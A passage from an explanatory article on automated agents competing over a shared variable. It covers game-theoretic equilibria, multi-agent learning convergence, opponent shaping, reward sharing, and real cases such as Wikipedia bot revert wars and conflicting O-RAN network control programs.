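The potential is shaped like a bowl, and its single lowest point is the equilibrium. The targets enter only through the last two terms, which tilt the bowl. Gentil and Bhaya conclude that conflict between goals moves the equilibrium but doesn't affect whether it is unique, which depends on the players' influence and the penalty on effort. Widening or narrowing a disagreement therefore changes how bad the outcome is but never creates a second equilibrium. The owners can do better only by changing the game or by keeping to an agreement that each would gain by breaking.

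The paper also compares the players with a planner who minimises their total cost. With p players, the planner responds to the state of the network as the players would if their influence counted p times as much. When the owners compete, the open-window draught from the last section cools the room by 0.48 degrees. A planner running both machines would heat with both, at about 4.9 units each, and limit the drop to 0.24 degrees. The competing owners therefore put far too much effort into working against each other and too little into countering the draught. Each counts only their own benefit from keeping the room near 22 degrees.

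In Gentil and Bhaya's worked example, two players try to influence the opinions of three people in a network. Each player wants one person's opinion at 1 and the other two at 0, but one player chooses the first person and the other chooses the third. Once the network had settled under competition, the players' combined cost for a step was 1.576. With a planner starting from the same opinions, it would have been 1.349, so competition raised the cost by 16.8 per cent.

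That is much smaller than the elevenfold increase in the room, for several likely reasons. The price of effort in the example is 1, and at that price even the two thermostats would only double their owners' cost. The players also agree about the second person. And because the first player mostly influences the first person and the second player the third, less of their effort cancels out. According to the paper, the figure applies to one state of one network and sets no bound on how bad competition can be.

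Distance from a compromise is also a poor measure of the harm. In the same example, the opinions ended 0.535 from the midpoint between the two goals. They could not have come closer to it than 0.401, whatever goals the players had, because two players with one control each can't set three opinions independently.

Another experiment gave the players a common goal for everyone except one person. As in the room, the planner would have done nothing in any of these cases, so the whole loss came from conflict. At the largest disagreement tested, the loss was 0.201 when they disagreed about the first person, 0.183 for the third and 0.179 for the second. Disagreement about the second person did the least damage, even though that person has the most influence in the network. Finding the most damaging conflict would therefore require knowing how the players' controls act on the network, as well as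 how much influence each person has.

### How far from the targets the result can be

In the room, the equilibrium temperature always lies between the lowest and the highest of three numbers, the resting temperature and the two targets. The weighted average implies this, but the same is true for any number of agents, as long as each prefers less effort and a temperature closer to its target. Suppose the room rested at 22 and ended above 24, the higher target. Somebody would have to be heating it, and that person would save effort and get closer to their target by heating less.

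The temperature can still settle between the resting value and both targets. If the owners want 26 and 28 degrees in a room that rests at 22, and c is 1, the room settles at 25.3. Both owners want more heat, but each leaves some of the heating to the other. A planner would bring the room to 26. With one quantity, the agents' pushing cannot cause an overshoot, a result beyond everybody's target.

Overshoot becomes possible when each action also affects a second quantity. In the best-known case, from economics, a central bank sets monetary policy, a government sets taxes and spending, and both policies affect output and prices. *Interactions of Commitment and Discretion in Monetary and Fiscal Policies* (Dixit and Lambertini, 2003) analyzes a central bank that is more conservative than the government. When both choose freely, the Nash equilibrium has lower output and higher prices than either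 considers ideal.

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a related model from Dixit and Lambertini's *Monetary-Fiscal Policy Interactions and Commitment Versus Discretion in a Monetary Union*. Its overshoot is in the opposite direction, towards high output and low inflation. In the main version, loosening either monetary or fiscal policy raises both output and inflation. Each authority has an ideal level for both quantities, and its loss is half the sum of the squared deviations from those levels, with a weight on the output term.

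This example uses one country and sets every coefficient to one for illustration. The central bank wants output at 100 and inflation at 2 per cent, while the government wants 101 and 3 per cent. With the public's expectations held fixed, one unit of monetary expansion adds one point to output and one to inflation, and one unit of fiscal expansion adds two points to output and one to inflation.

When both authorities' conditions hold, output is 103 and inflation is −1 per cent. Both authorities think output is too high and inflation too low, but neither will change its policy. For the bank, output is 3 points too high and inflation 3 points too low. Looser money would bring inflation closer to the bank's ideal but push output further from it, and the two effects cancel. For the government, output is 2 points too high and inflation 4 points too low. The inflation gap is twice as large, but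 a fiscal expansion moves output twice as much as inflation, so the effects again cancel.

In the room example, each owner pushed the temperature only towards the target. Here, an authority will accept or cause a worse value of one quantity to get a better value of the other. The fiscal authority expands to raise output, the bank tightens to lower inflation, and Dixit and Lambertini call the result a non-cooperative "race". If the government instead tightened by one unit and the bank loosened by one, inflation would stay the same and output would fall to 102, which both prefer.

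In this example, a small disagreement leads to large losses. If either the bank or the government accepted the other's ideal point, its loss would be 1. At the equilibrium, their losses are 9 and 10.

The direction of the overshoot depends on the instruments. Lambertini (2005), in *Monetary-Fiscal Interactions with a Conservative Central Bank*, explains that fiscal policy in the 2003 paper is a production subsidy, which raises output, lowers prices and wastes some resources. When output is low and prices are high, a larger subsidy would improve both, so only the waste can be deterring the government from raising it. The bank doesn't tighten monetary policy because that would lower output further. In Lambertini's own model, fiscal policy is public spending, which raises both output and prices, and the equilibrium has higher output and lower inflation than is best for society. She finds that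 this equilibrium can lie beyond both authorities' goals, depending on the shocks that hit the economy, so side effects make overshoot possible but not certain.

In this model, the bad outcome comes from the authorities' different targets, not their different priorities. If they agree on the ideal levels of output and inflation, they reach them, even when one cares mostly about output and the other mostly about inflation. Dixit and Lambertini (2002), in *Symbiosis of Monetary and Fiscal Policies in a Monetary Union*, show this for a union of several countries. At the shared ideal, neither authority has an error to correct, so the weights they put on output and inflation make no difference. The result assumes that there are enough instruments to reach all the targets and that using them carries no penalty. Two owners who both wanted 26 degrees would still stop a little short of it, because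 they also want to limit their effort.

When the targets differ, the 2003 paper lists joint commitment by both authorities, identical targets, and a complete separation of tasks as ways to reach the best available outcome. In Lambertini's model, separation means that the bank considers only inflation, while the government considers output and the harm its own spending does.

### Foresight

At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs fixed. If the heater's owner switched off and the cooler kept running at 20 units, her loss would be 484. But the cooler's owner would have no reason to keep running it at 20 units with the heater off. He would cut back to 1.8, the room would settle at 20.2 degrees, and her loss would be 14.6, a third of what it is in the standoff.

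She can do slightly better by committing to a low effort before her neighbour chooses his. Her best choice is 3.2 units. He then chooses 4.7, the room settles at 20.5 degrees, and her loss is 13.5 while his is 2.5. Game theorists call this *leadership*, although here the leader does worse than the follower. Both owners do better than they would without a leader, but each would prefer to follow.

The two authorities also do better when one of them moves first. If the central bank in the illustration moves first and allows for the government's reply, output is 101.2 and inflation 2.6 per cent. The bank's loss falls from 9 to 0.9 and the government's from 10 to 0.1. In the 2003 paper, Dixit and Lambertini find that it is generally better for the government to move first than the bank. They also find that if the government remains free to react, a bank that binds itself to a full policy rule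 gains no more than it would by moving first. A binding promise by the government keeps its value even when the bank is free to react.

The leader has to be able to stick to its choice. Once the cooler has settled at 4.7 units, the heater's owner would gain by raising her effort from 3.2 to 6.1. If her neighbour expects that, he won't hold back in the first place, and the race resumes.

### Repeated play

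Agents that interact repeatedly can sustain restraint without a leader. Suppose the owners choose their efforts every day, and each follows the rule "stay off as long as the other has stayed off, and otherwise run at 20 units forever". Compared with keeping the truce, an owner who breaks it gains 3.6 on the first day and loses 40 on every day after. The truce holds if each owner gives the next day at least one twelfth as much weight as the present one. That weight could be the chance that the two will still be sharing the room tomorrow.

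If the penalty per unit of effort is c, the required weight is c/(1 + 2c). This is a third when c is 1 and about one hundredth when c is 0.01. A lower penalty makes the standoff worse for the agents, which also makes the threat of one a stronger deterrent. Far-sighted agents with a very low penalty could therefore be the most peaceful, but they could also lose the most if their truce fails.

The truce is not guaranteed, because running at 20 units every day is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. So are many arrangements between that and the truce, including unequal ones that the owners would have to bargain over. The truce also collapses if the owners know which day is the last. No later punishment is possible on that day, so both play the only equilibrium of the single game. Since their last-day choices are already settled, they cannot credibly threaten punishment the day before either,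 and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. This argument depends on the single game having just one equilibrium, the property that Gentil and Bhaya prove. The players in their model look only one step ahead, and Gentil and Bhaya keep their results separate from games in which players anticipate later responses.

Such games can even have more than one equilibrium. *Uncertainty-driven symmetry-breaking and stochastic stability in a generic differential game of lobbying* (Boucekkine, Prieur and colleagues, 2021) models two lobbyists with opposite interests who push the same piece of legislation while random shocks also move it. In the equilibria it studies, each lobbyist's strategy depends only on the current state of the law and is a best response from every state. There is always an equilibrium in which both lobbyists behave alike. When the uncertainty is large enough, there are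 two more in which they behave differently.

The truce in the room can also break down by mistake, because a thermometer doesn't show who changed the temperature. If a warm afternoon warms the room by a degree, the cooler's owner may conclude that the heater is on and start a fight that neither owner wanted. A more forgiving rule would avoid some of these mistakes, but it would also let a little secret heating go unpunished.

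## Do learning agents escape the bad equilibrium or converge to it?

In the two-thermostat room, agents that learn by improving on their own objectives end up in the standoff, even if they start with both machines off. They can avoid it if a designer changes those objectives or makes each agent account for how the other learns.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives rewards or costs, and shifts towards the actions that did well. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several programs learn at once in the same environment. The simplest of these programs are *independent learners*, which use only their own observations and rewards and treat the others as part of the environment. An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. *Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy in small steps, each in the direction that improves the agent's own result fastest.

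### Gradient steps in the room

Suppose a learning program sets the effort of each machine. The targets are 20 and 24, the price of effort c is 0.1, and both efforts start at zero. At each step, both programs calculate the slope of their own cost and move their effort downhill by 0.1 times that slope. The heater's slope is 2(q − 24) + 0.2u₂, so each step changes its effort by

0.2 × (24 − q) − 0.02 × u₂

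The first term adds effort in proportion to the error, as an integral controller does. The second removes 2 per cent of the existing effort, because effort is penalised. The cooler's rule is the same with 20 in place of 24.

After one step the heater is at +0.4 and the cooler at −0.4. If the cooler had stayed off, this step would have cut the heater's cost from 4 to 2.58. Because both moved, the room is still at 22 degrees and each cost has risen to 4.02. Every later step also leaves the temperature unchanged and raises both costs.

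| Step | Effort of each machine | Temperature | Cost to each owner | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 22 | 4.02 | −3.2 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 22 | 5.3 | −26.6 |
| 50 | 12.7 | 22 | 20.2 | −69.4 |
| 150 | 19.0 | 22 | 40.2 | −79.8 |
| Limit | 20 | 22 | 44 | −80 |

As with the integral controllers, it helps to follow the sum and the difference of the efforts separately. Each step multiplies the sum by 0.58. If the heater had started at 5 units and the room at 27 degrees, the temperature would have fallen to 22.3 within five steps. The difference u₂ − u₁ approaches 40, but each step closes only 2 per cent of the remaining distance, so covering 95 per cent of it takes about 150 steps. The sum settles quickly because both programs react to the temperature. The difference doesn't affect the temperature, so only the penalty on effort slows its growth.

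For a step size η, the two factors are 1 − η(4 + 2c) for the sum and 1 − 2ηc for the difference. At c = 0.01 and the same step size, the difference takes about 1,500 steps to settle, as each machine's effort heads toward 200 units. At c = 0, the difference would grow by 0.8 a step forever. Larger steps speed up convergence, but above a step size of about 0.48 the total effort overshoots further each time and the temperature swings more and more widely.

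Anyone who judged the training by the temperature alone would conclude that it had finished before it started. Meanwhile each owner's cost rises elevenfold.

### What a convergence guarantee promises

The last column of the table is the potential from the previous section. Its slope with respect to each agent's effort matches the slope of that agent's own cost, so when both programs move at once, together they perform gradient descent on the potential. With small enough steps, they always reach its single lowest point, the costly equilibrium, from any starting point.

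The standard measure of success in this field, the *Nash gap*, doesn't detect the problem. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) defines the gap of a set of policies as the most that any agent could gain by changing its own policy alone. With both machines off, the gap is 3.6, since either owner could reduce their cost from 4 to 0.36. In the standoff the gap is zero, so by this measure the programs in the table improve until they reach the best possible score.

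Most environments for reinforcement learning also have a *state*, such as a position or a stock level, which the agents' actions change over time. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extend potentials to games with states. In a *Markov potential game*, whenever one agent changes its policy, the change in its long-run reward matches the change in a single shared function, whatever the starting state. They prove that independent policy gradient then comes within ε of a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone, in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². If the agents must estimate their gradients from sampled experience, the bound is proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64 instead of 4.

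The theorem requires finitely many states and actions and a sufficiently small step size, and the sampled version also requires every agent to keep trying random actions. The bound grows with the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound more than 100,000 times larger, other things equal. The theorem guarantees only that the agents reach one of the equilibria, which can give an agent different rewards.

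Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) covers large state spaces, but it has to assume that an equilibrium exists when the state space is infinite. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) studies games that have only an approximate potential.

### Conflicts without a potential

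The room has a potential partly because effort and temperature vary smoothly. A conflict over a shared quantity can easily lack one, as an example from Leonardos and colleagues shows. The world has two states. Agent A earns 2 in the first state and nothing in the second, and agent B earns the reverse. At each step, each agent can flip the state or leave it, and two flips cancel out. If A follows a fixed rule, B can always choose the action that takes the world to B's preferred state, and A can do the same to B. So no pair of fixed rules is an equilibrium. Every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in fixed rules, so this game isn't one, and the convergence theorem doesn't apply. Two software agents that can both write to one on/off setting, and want opposite values, are in much the same position.

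Memory can also destroy the potential. *On Linear Quadratic Potential Games* (Hosseinirad, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2023) studies *linear-quadratic games*, in which each agent's effort moves the state in proportion to its size and each agent minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and squared efforts, as in the room. In the paper's simplest case, the state is one number that carries over from step to step, and two agents try to bring it to zero. If the agents fix their whole schedules of effort in advance, the game can have a potential even when they weigh effort differently, as long as they weigh errors alike. The test for a potential depends only on the curvature of the weighted sums, so giving the agents different targets would not change this result.

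If the agents instead use feedback, choosing each effort from the current state, the game has a potential only if their costs are identical at every stage after the first. The heater's owner would have to include her neighbour's effort in her own cost, with the same weight that he gives it. Hosseinirad and colleagues point out that two earlier papers wrongly classed such games as potential games. Real thermostats use feedback, so the convergence theorem generally doesn't cover a room that holds its heat from one step to the next.

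Learning agents can fail to converge to an equilibrium in games of this kind. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) analyses players who use feedback over an unlimited time horizon. All the gradients vanish only at Nash equilibria, so the players can't get stuck anywhere else. But an equilibrium may be a *saddle point* of the learning process, which draws the players in from some directions and pushes them away in others. Players who start at random near such an equilibrium will almost surely move away from it, however small their steps.

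To find out how common this is, Mazumdar and colleagues generated random two-player games with two state variables, 1,000 for each setting of the costs and controls. Depending on the setting, between 0 and 25 per cent of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradient would avoid. In two of these games, they started the players close to the equilibrium and let them learn. In both, the players' policies moved away from it and settled into a limit cycle, and their average policies over time did not match the equilibrium either. A single learner in such a system does not have this problem, and two players with exactly opposed interests always converge if they start close enough to the equilibrium.

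The players in these games share a target, zero for every state variable, but conflict because they weight the variables differently. In the two simulated games, one player gives errors in the first variable a weight of 0.01 and errors in the second a weight of 1, while the other uses weights of 1 and 0.147. The result therefore shows that learning can fail in games with the same kind of costs as the room, but not how often it fails when agents disagree about targets. A cycle is also not a useful escape, because the costs along it need not be lower than at the equilibrium.

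Other researchers have proved convergence under stricter conditions. Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium*, prove it for a finite time horizon when the system has enough random noise. Their method is *natural policy gradient*, which rescales each step according to how much the state varies. *Policy Optimization finds Nash Equilibrium in Regularized General-Sum LQ Games* (2024) adds a regularising term to the costs and proves convergence if that term meets a certain condition.

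Guan, Salizzoni and colleagues (2024), in *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, reused one of the two games in which Mazumdar and colleagues had found a cycle. Natural policy gradient, started near the equilibrium, converged with a step size of 0.1, but they report that it fails if the step size is not chosen carefully. Their method converged in far fewer rounds, but it solves for all the players' new policies jointly, so it needs either a central solver or players who all know the full model, including each other's cost functions.

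Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, stabilise learning by adding a penalty for straying from a reference policy. They prove that with a large enough penalty weight ρ, learning converges when it starts close enough, even if the reference is poor. In their numerical example, a weight of 0.001 was enough. The penalty also biases the outcome, because the players settle roughly at a weighted average of the equilibrium and the reference, with weight ρ/(1 + ρ) on the reference.

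Li and colleagues treat this bias as an error to keep small. In the room example, the bias would help if the reference were leaving both machines off. With ρ = 1, each machine would settle at 10 units instead of 20, and each owner's cost, excluding the added penalty, would fall from 44 to 14. All the other methods in this group are designed to reach the equilibrium reliably, so they don't help agents when the equilibrium itself is bad for them.

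### The order of updates

Gradient learners take small steps, but agents that understand the game could jump straight to their *best response*, the effort that minimises their own cost given the others' last efforts. Gentil and Bhaya compare two ways of organising these jumps in the opinion networks described earlier. In sequential play, the players move one after another, each responding to the latest efforts. In parallel play, they all move at once, each responding to the previous round. Both have the same possible resting points, so no schedule leads to a better outcome. The order affects only whether the players reach a resting point and how fast.

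If the state of the network is held fixed, best responses always converge when players take turns, and they also always converge when two players move simultaneously. Starting with both machines off, the two owners in the room would get 95 per cent of the way to the standoff in 16 rounds if they took turns or 32 if they moved simultaneously.

A third player can make parallel play unstable. Suppose the room has three machines, c is 0.1, and their total effort is one unit too high. Each owner cuts back to offset the excess from the other two machines, so together they overcorrect. The total is then 1.8 units too low, then 3.3 too high, and the swings keep growing. Parallel play with three machines converges only if c is above 1.

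In Gentil and Bhaya's example, three players influence all three people in a network equally, so each error counts three times. If the opinions stay fixed, simultaneous play converges only when the penalty on effort, c, is above 3. If the opinions also move after every round, c must be above 7.5. At c = 6, a deviation from equilibrium shrinks by a third each round when opinions are fixed, but grows by about 22 per cent a round when they move. Sequential play converges in this example for every positive c, whether or not the opinions move.

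Testing the players against a fixed state can also wrongly suggest that play will diverge. In another of Gentil and Bhaya's networks, with c = 0.5, parallel play diverges when the state is fixed but converges when the state moves.

*Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) finds the same contrast in a different game. Best responses converge when players move one at a time, in any order, as long as every player eventually gets a turn. A simple counterexample shows that they may not converge when players move simultaneously.

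Gradient steps have a similar weakness when there are many machines. At a step size of 0.1 and c = 0.1, nine machines in the room would settle, but with a tenth the total effort would swing further at each step. This could happen even with the same programs that worked well in pairs.

### Opponent shaping

An independent learner ignores how its actions affect what the others learn. *Opponent shaping* methods take this into account. The best known is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A LOLA agent calculates how its policy will change the opponent's next learning step, and includes the resulting effect on its own reward when it updates that policy.

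In the room, a program that takes this into account uses less effort. If the heater adds one unit, the cooler's next gradient step adds 0.2 units of cooling, so the extra unit is worth 0.8 degrees to the heater's program instead of one. If both programs correct their gradients for this effect alone, their efforts settle at 16 instead of 20, and each owner's cost falls from 44 to 29.6. If only the heater's program does so, the room settles at 21.8 degrees, and the costs are 36.2 for the heater's owner and 35.2 for the cooler's. Both owners are still better off than in the standoff, and the cooler's owner, whose program is the ordinary learner, gains slightly more than the shaper's.

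Looking further ahead would help more. The cooler's full best response would cancel 91 per cent of any extra heat. If both programs allowed for a response of that size, each would run at 1.8 units and each owner's cost would be 4.3, close to the cost with both machines off. But the programs would no longer be at a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because each would hold back only to allow for the other's response. If one stopped adjusting, the other would gain by running its machine harder.

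LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, needs to know the opponent's learning rule, and relies on noisy higher-order derivatives, according to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). The paper also describes a second family of methods, which learn to shape opponents by observing how those opponents change. In Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), each choice of a new policy is an action in a longer game, so the agent can learn to influence an opponent over many rounds of learning.

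Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, try to remove the need for inside knowledge. Their method, DUOS, uses one neural network as a learning rule for another. After each match, the first network takes in the agent's record of play and own payoffs, and outputs changes to the second network, which chooses the actions. They trained the rule to maximise the agent's reward over a whole simulated lifetime of 100 matches. They first trained it against a mix of opponents, with 40 per cent of the weight on copies of itself, 40 per cent on *naive learners*, which treat the opponent's policy as fixed, and the rest on opponents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. In six further rounds, they trained new opponents to exploit the current rule and added them to the mix.

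DUOS ranked first on average score in a tournament against established shaping methods, some of which could see their opponents' policies or parameters. It also ranked first when each method played copies of itself. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma, three other repeated games with two choices per player, and Coin Game, a social dilemma commonly used as a test. None of these games lets players vary their effort continuously or penalizes them for pushing harder.

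In the two-choice games, DUOS also sees what its opponent did in every round. An agent in the room sees a temperature, and it can work out the other machine's effort only if it knows what the weather is doing. This is a serious gap between the tests and the problem, because a learner can do little to shape its opponent's behaviour if it can't distinguish the opponent's actions from the effects of a draught.

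*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies a method called Advantage Alignment to an investment game. This method seems a closer fit because it handles continuous actions and more than two agents. In reinforcement learning, an action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the agent's average choice. Under Advantage Alignment, each agent multiplies the other agents' advantages by a running total of its own past advantages, then adds the result to its own current advantage. If the running total is positive, the agent favours actions that benefit the others, and if it is negative, the agent favours actions that harm them. In a standoff, this could restore a truce or prolong the fight, depending on how the interaction began.

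Lee and colleagues note that shaping techniques can lead to cooperation but can also exploit other learners. A principal who deploys a shaping agent against a naive one could be aiming for either.

### Sharing rewards

A more direct approach is to make each agent's reward depend partly on the others' rewards. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) lets agents agree to keep a fixed share of their own future rewards and pass the rest to the others. If each of n agents keeps 1/n, they all maximise the same total. The paper defines the *self-interest level* of a game as the largest share that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate.

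In the room example, suppose each program minimises a weighted sum of the two owners' costs, with weight s on its own owner's cost and 1 − s on the other's. Each machine's effort then settles at (4 − 2/s)/c.

| Share of own cost kept, s | Effort of each machine | Cost to each owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 44 |
| 0.9 | 17.8 | 35.6 |
| 0.75 | 13.3 | 21.8 |
| 0.6 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 |

Because effort is continuous, the agents do not switch from fighting to cooperating at a threshold. They still put some effort into opposing each other whenever they keep a share above one half. If cooperation means leaving both machines off, the self-interest level of this game is therefore one half, the lowest possible value for two agents. Partial sharing still helps, since keeping three quarters halves the cost.

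Sharing rewards completely can make learning harder. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test games for multi-agent learning, finds that agents in all of its environments need to exchange some rewards to reach good outcomes. But when every agent receives the same reward, an agent has difficulty telling which of its own actions earned it, and can benefit from the others' work without contributing. This should be a minor problem for two thermostats, but it would be a larger one for fifty agents that share a budget.

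Reward sharing also requires agents to have access to each other's rewards. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, try to remove this requirement. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward, applies that model to what it observes happening to the others, and includes the estimates in its objective. They tested three games in which independent learners fail to cooperate. In Escape Room, some agents must take a penalty to pull a lever so that others can leave. In Clean Up, agents must clean a river so that apples keep growing, and in Commons Harvest, they must leave apples uneaten so that more can grow.

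The best version of the method outperformed ordinary independent learning in all three games. It matched agents that could see the true rewards in Escape Room and Clean Up, but earned less in total than they did in Commons Harvest. In the main experiments every agent had the same reward function, so an agent could use the model of its own reward to estimate the others' rewards. Mohamed and colleagues note that when reward functions differ, the agent estimates what it would itself receive in the other's place.

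Agents with conflicting targets differ in this respect. At 22 degrees, the heater's program would judge that the neighbour was two degrees too cold, so it would heat for him as well as for its owner. If each program gave its estimate of the other owner's cost the same weight as its own cost, both machines would run at 40 units and each owner's cost would rise from 44 to 164. If each program used the other owner's true cost instead, with the same weight, both machines would stay off.

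## Where have automated systems fought over the same variable?

Automated systems have fought over the text of Wikipedia pages, the capacity of a mobile network, the humidity of data centres and the pitch of an airliner. Few such conflicts are documented in detail, and in most of those that are, the people behind the agents did not disagree with each other.

### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia keeps every version of every page, so it has the best record of programs undoing each other's work. Volunteers run *bots*, programs that edit from their own accounts to fix spelling, repair links or remove vandalism. The shared quantity is the text of a page. A *revert* is an edit that restores an earlier version, cancelling all changes made since.

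In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) studied reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia over roughly its first ten years and identified 1,549 bots. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other humans about three times. But bots make far more edits than people do, and only 0.2 per cent of their edits reverted other bots, compared with 7.9 per cent of human edits that reverted other people.

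The better evidence of fighting was that bots returned each other's reverts. On English Wikipedia, this happened in 46 per cent of bot pairs with any reverts between them, compared with 9 per cent of human pairs. Reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, and an exchange could go on for years. Most of the reverts involved bots that maintained links between language editions. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement", probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

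Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed that reverts between bots are usually conflicts. Both had contributed to Wikipedia for more than ten years and had worked for the foundation that runs it. They rebuilt the data for seven language editions up to the end of 2016 and found 924,945 reverts between bots, 561,936 of them in articles. They then investigated individual cases and sorted the rest by the comments the bots left with their edits.

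One of their cases concerns the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In 2009 a human editor added spaces around the dash in its title, and a bot called Xqbot updated an old link to match. Seven months later another human editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the same link, which restored its earlier text. Both bots ran the same code and had the same target, the article's current title, but the data records the second update as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot.

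Updates of this kind, to redirects and to links between languages, made up 95.8 per cent of the reverts between bots in articles. The median reverted edit had stood for 62 days. In 93.9 per cent of cases, the reverted bot never reverted back on that page. The earlier figure of 46 per cent is consistent with this because it counts pairs of bots and includes replies on any page. Two bots that each update thousands of links will eventually revert each other, even if neither ever reverts back on the same page.

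Geiger and Halfaker estimated that real conflict accounted for no more than 4 per cent of the reverts in articles, and probably about 0.5 per cent, or some 3,000 reverts. Only the first study's counts and its evidence of a few long fights still stand. Tsvetkova and colleagues had themselves noted that disagreements were a small share of the bots' work, and they believed that the trouble over language links had ended in 2013, when a central database took them over. Measured by reverts, though, the clean-up looks like the biggest fight of all, because one bot, Addbot, undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days while removing the redundant links with the community's approval.

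One real conflict, between the Wikipedia bots Mathbot and FrescoBot, lasted from April 2010 to October 2012. Mathbot updated lists of mathematical topics every day and wrote each link in a long form that gave the article's name twice. Every month or two, FrescoBot shortened these links, and the next day Mathbot restored the long form. Readers saw the same words either way, which may be why two and a half years and 41 reverts passed before somebody raised the matter and a developer fixed it. Mathbot's version was in place nearly all the time because Mathbot ran so much more often, which shows that an agent can win a conflict over a setting by writing to it more often.

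A more intense fight broke out in July 2016 between AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, and CyberBot II, which was supposed to add archive links to references whose web pages had disappeared. A bug made CyberBot II delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT restored the text, CyberBot II deleted it again, and the two reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. CyberBot II's comments still described its edits as rescuing sources. Sorting reverts by their comments can therefore misclassify them, though Geiger and Halfaker also checked random samples of the edits themselves. After several editors complained, CyberBot II's developer switched it off, fixed the bug and restarted it.

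Conflicting targets can also come from an instruction that reaches only one of the agents. In 2009 Wikipedia's editors decided to rename a category of Super Nintendo games. An administrator told Cydebot to move the pages to the new category but forgot to update the page that another bot, RussBot, followed, so RussBot moved them back. RussBot's developer noticed, corrected the page and warned Cydebot's developer.

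In one Wikipedia dispute, the bots' owners did want different things. Mathbot's lists included links to redirects and disambiguation pages because mathematics editors used the lists as a working index. Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links, so other bots replaced them and Mathbot put them back. Dozens of people argued about it for two months, writing 17,500 words. They settled it by splitting the lists in two, so that the encyclopedia's lists would follow the guidelines and the mathematicians would keep a separate index elsewhere on the site.

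### Control programs in mobile networks

An *open radio access network*, or O-RAN, lets a phone company install control programs from different suppliers on one controller. These programs, called *xApps*, each adjust the network towards a goal of their own. The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the standards, expects them to conflict and distinguishes three types of conflict. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) defines them as follows:

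- in a *direct* conflict, programs request incompatible values for the same parameter;
- in an *indirect* conflict, they change different parameters to improve the same measure of performance;
- in an *implicit* conflict, they change different parameters to improve different measures, but still disturb each other.

Two agents that both set the number of servers are in direct conflict. The two thermostats are closer to the indirect type, since each runs its own machine and they share only the temperature. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) gives an example of implicit conflict, in which an energy-saving program and a load-balancing program together leave many users with a weak signal and failed handovers between cells. It also criticizes the official definitions for making the indirect and implicit types hard to tell apart.

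Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, measured a direct conflict between two programs on a working 5G test network with three phones. Every 10 seconds, both programs reset how one cell's capacity was divided between two *slices*, which are virtual networks for different groups of users. One program favoured the priority slice in proportion to its number of phones, and the other always split the capacity equally.

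With one phone on each slice, both formulas gave an equal split and the network was stable. After a minute, a third phone joined the priority slice. The first program's formula now gave that slice 58 per cent of the capacity, while the second program's still gave it 50. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of a phone's download speed averaged 2.96 megabits per second. In ten more runs, the controller rejected the second program's commands whenever the two conflicted, and that average fell to 0.65. Speeds varied more in every run without this rule than in any run with it. The average speed was also 6 per cent higher with the rule, but it differed so much from run to run that the increase could be due to chance.

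One program gave the phone on the ordinary slice a 42 per cent share and the other gave it 50 per cent, a difference of about a fifth. The phone's speed varied by much more than that, swinging between about 10 and 24 megabits per second in the worst run. Switching repeatedly between the two divisions probably did more harm than either would have done alone.

*Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues, 2026) tested two programs that work at different levels. One moved capacity between three slices according to demand. The other guaranteed 40 per cent of the cell's capacity to one phone in each slice. In 17 minutes, a detector recorded 147 direct, 49 indirect and 11 implicit conflicts.

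These counts show that the detector works, but not how often such programs would conflict in practice. The study counts a conflict as direct when a phone's guarantee exceeds its slice's cap. The slicing program never raised a cap above 39 per cent, so a guarantee of 40 broke the rule every time. A conflict is indirect when the guarantees add up to more than the whole cell, as three guarantees of 40 per cent always do. The detector ignored repeats within 20 seconds, so both totals depended mainly on the length of the test. A conflict is implicit when a slice's target changes at least four times within a set period. Only the slicing program set those targets, so these 11 episodes could have occurred without a second program. Sinha and colleagues counted incompatible commands but did not measure how the conflicts affected users.

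### Data centres and cloud software

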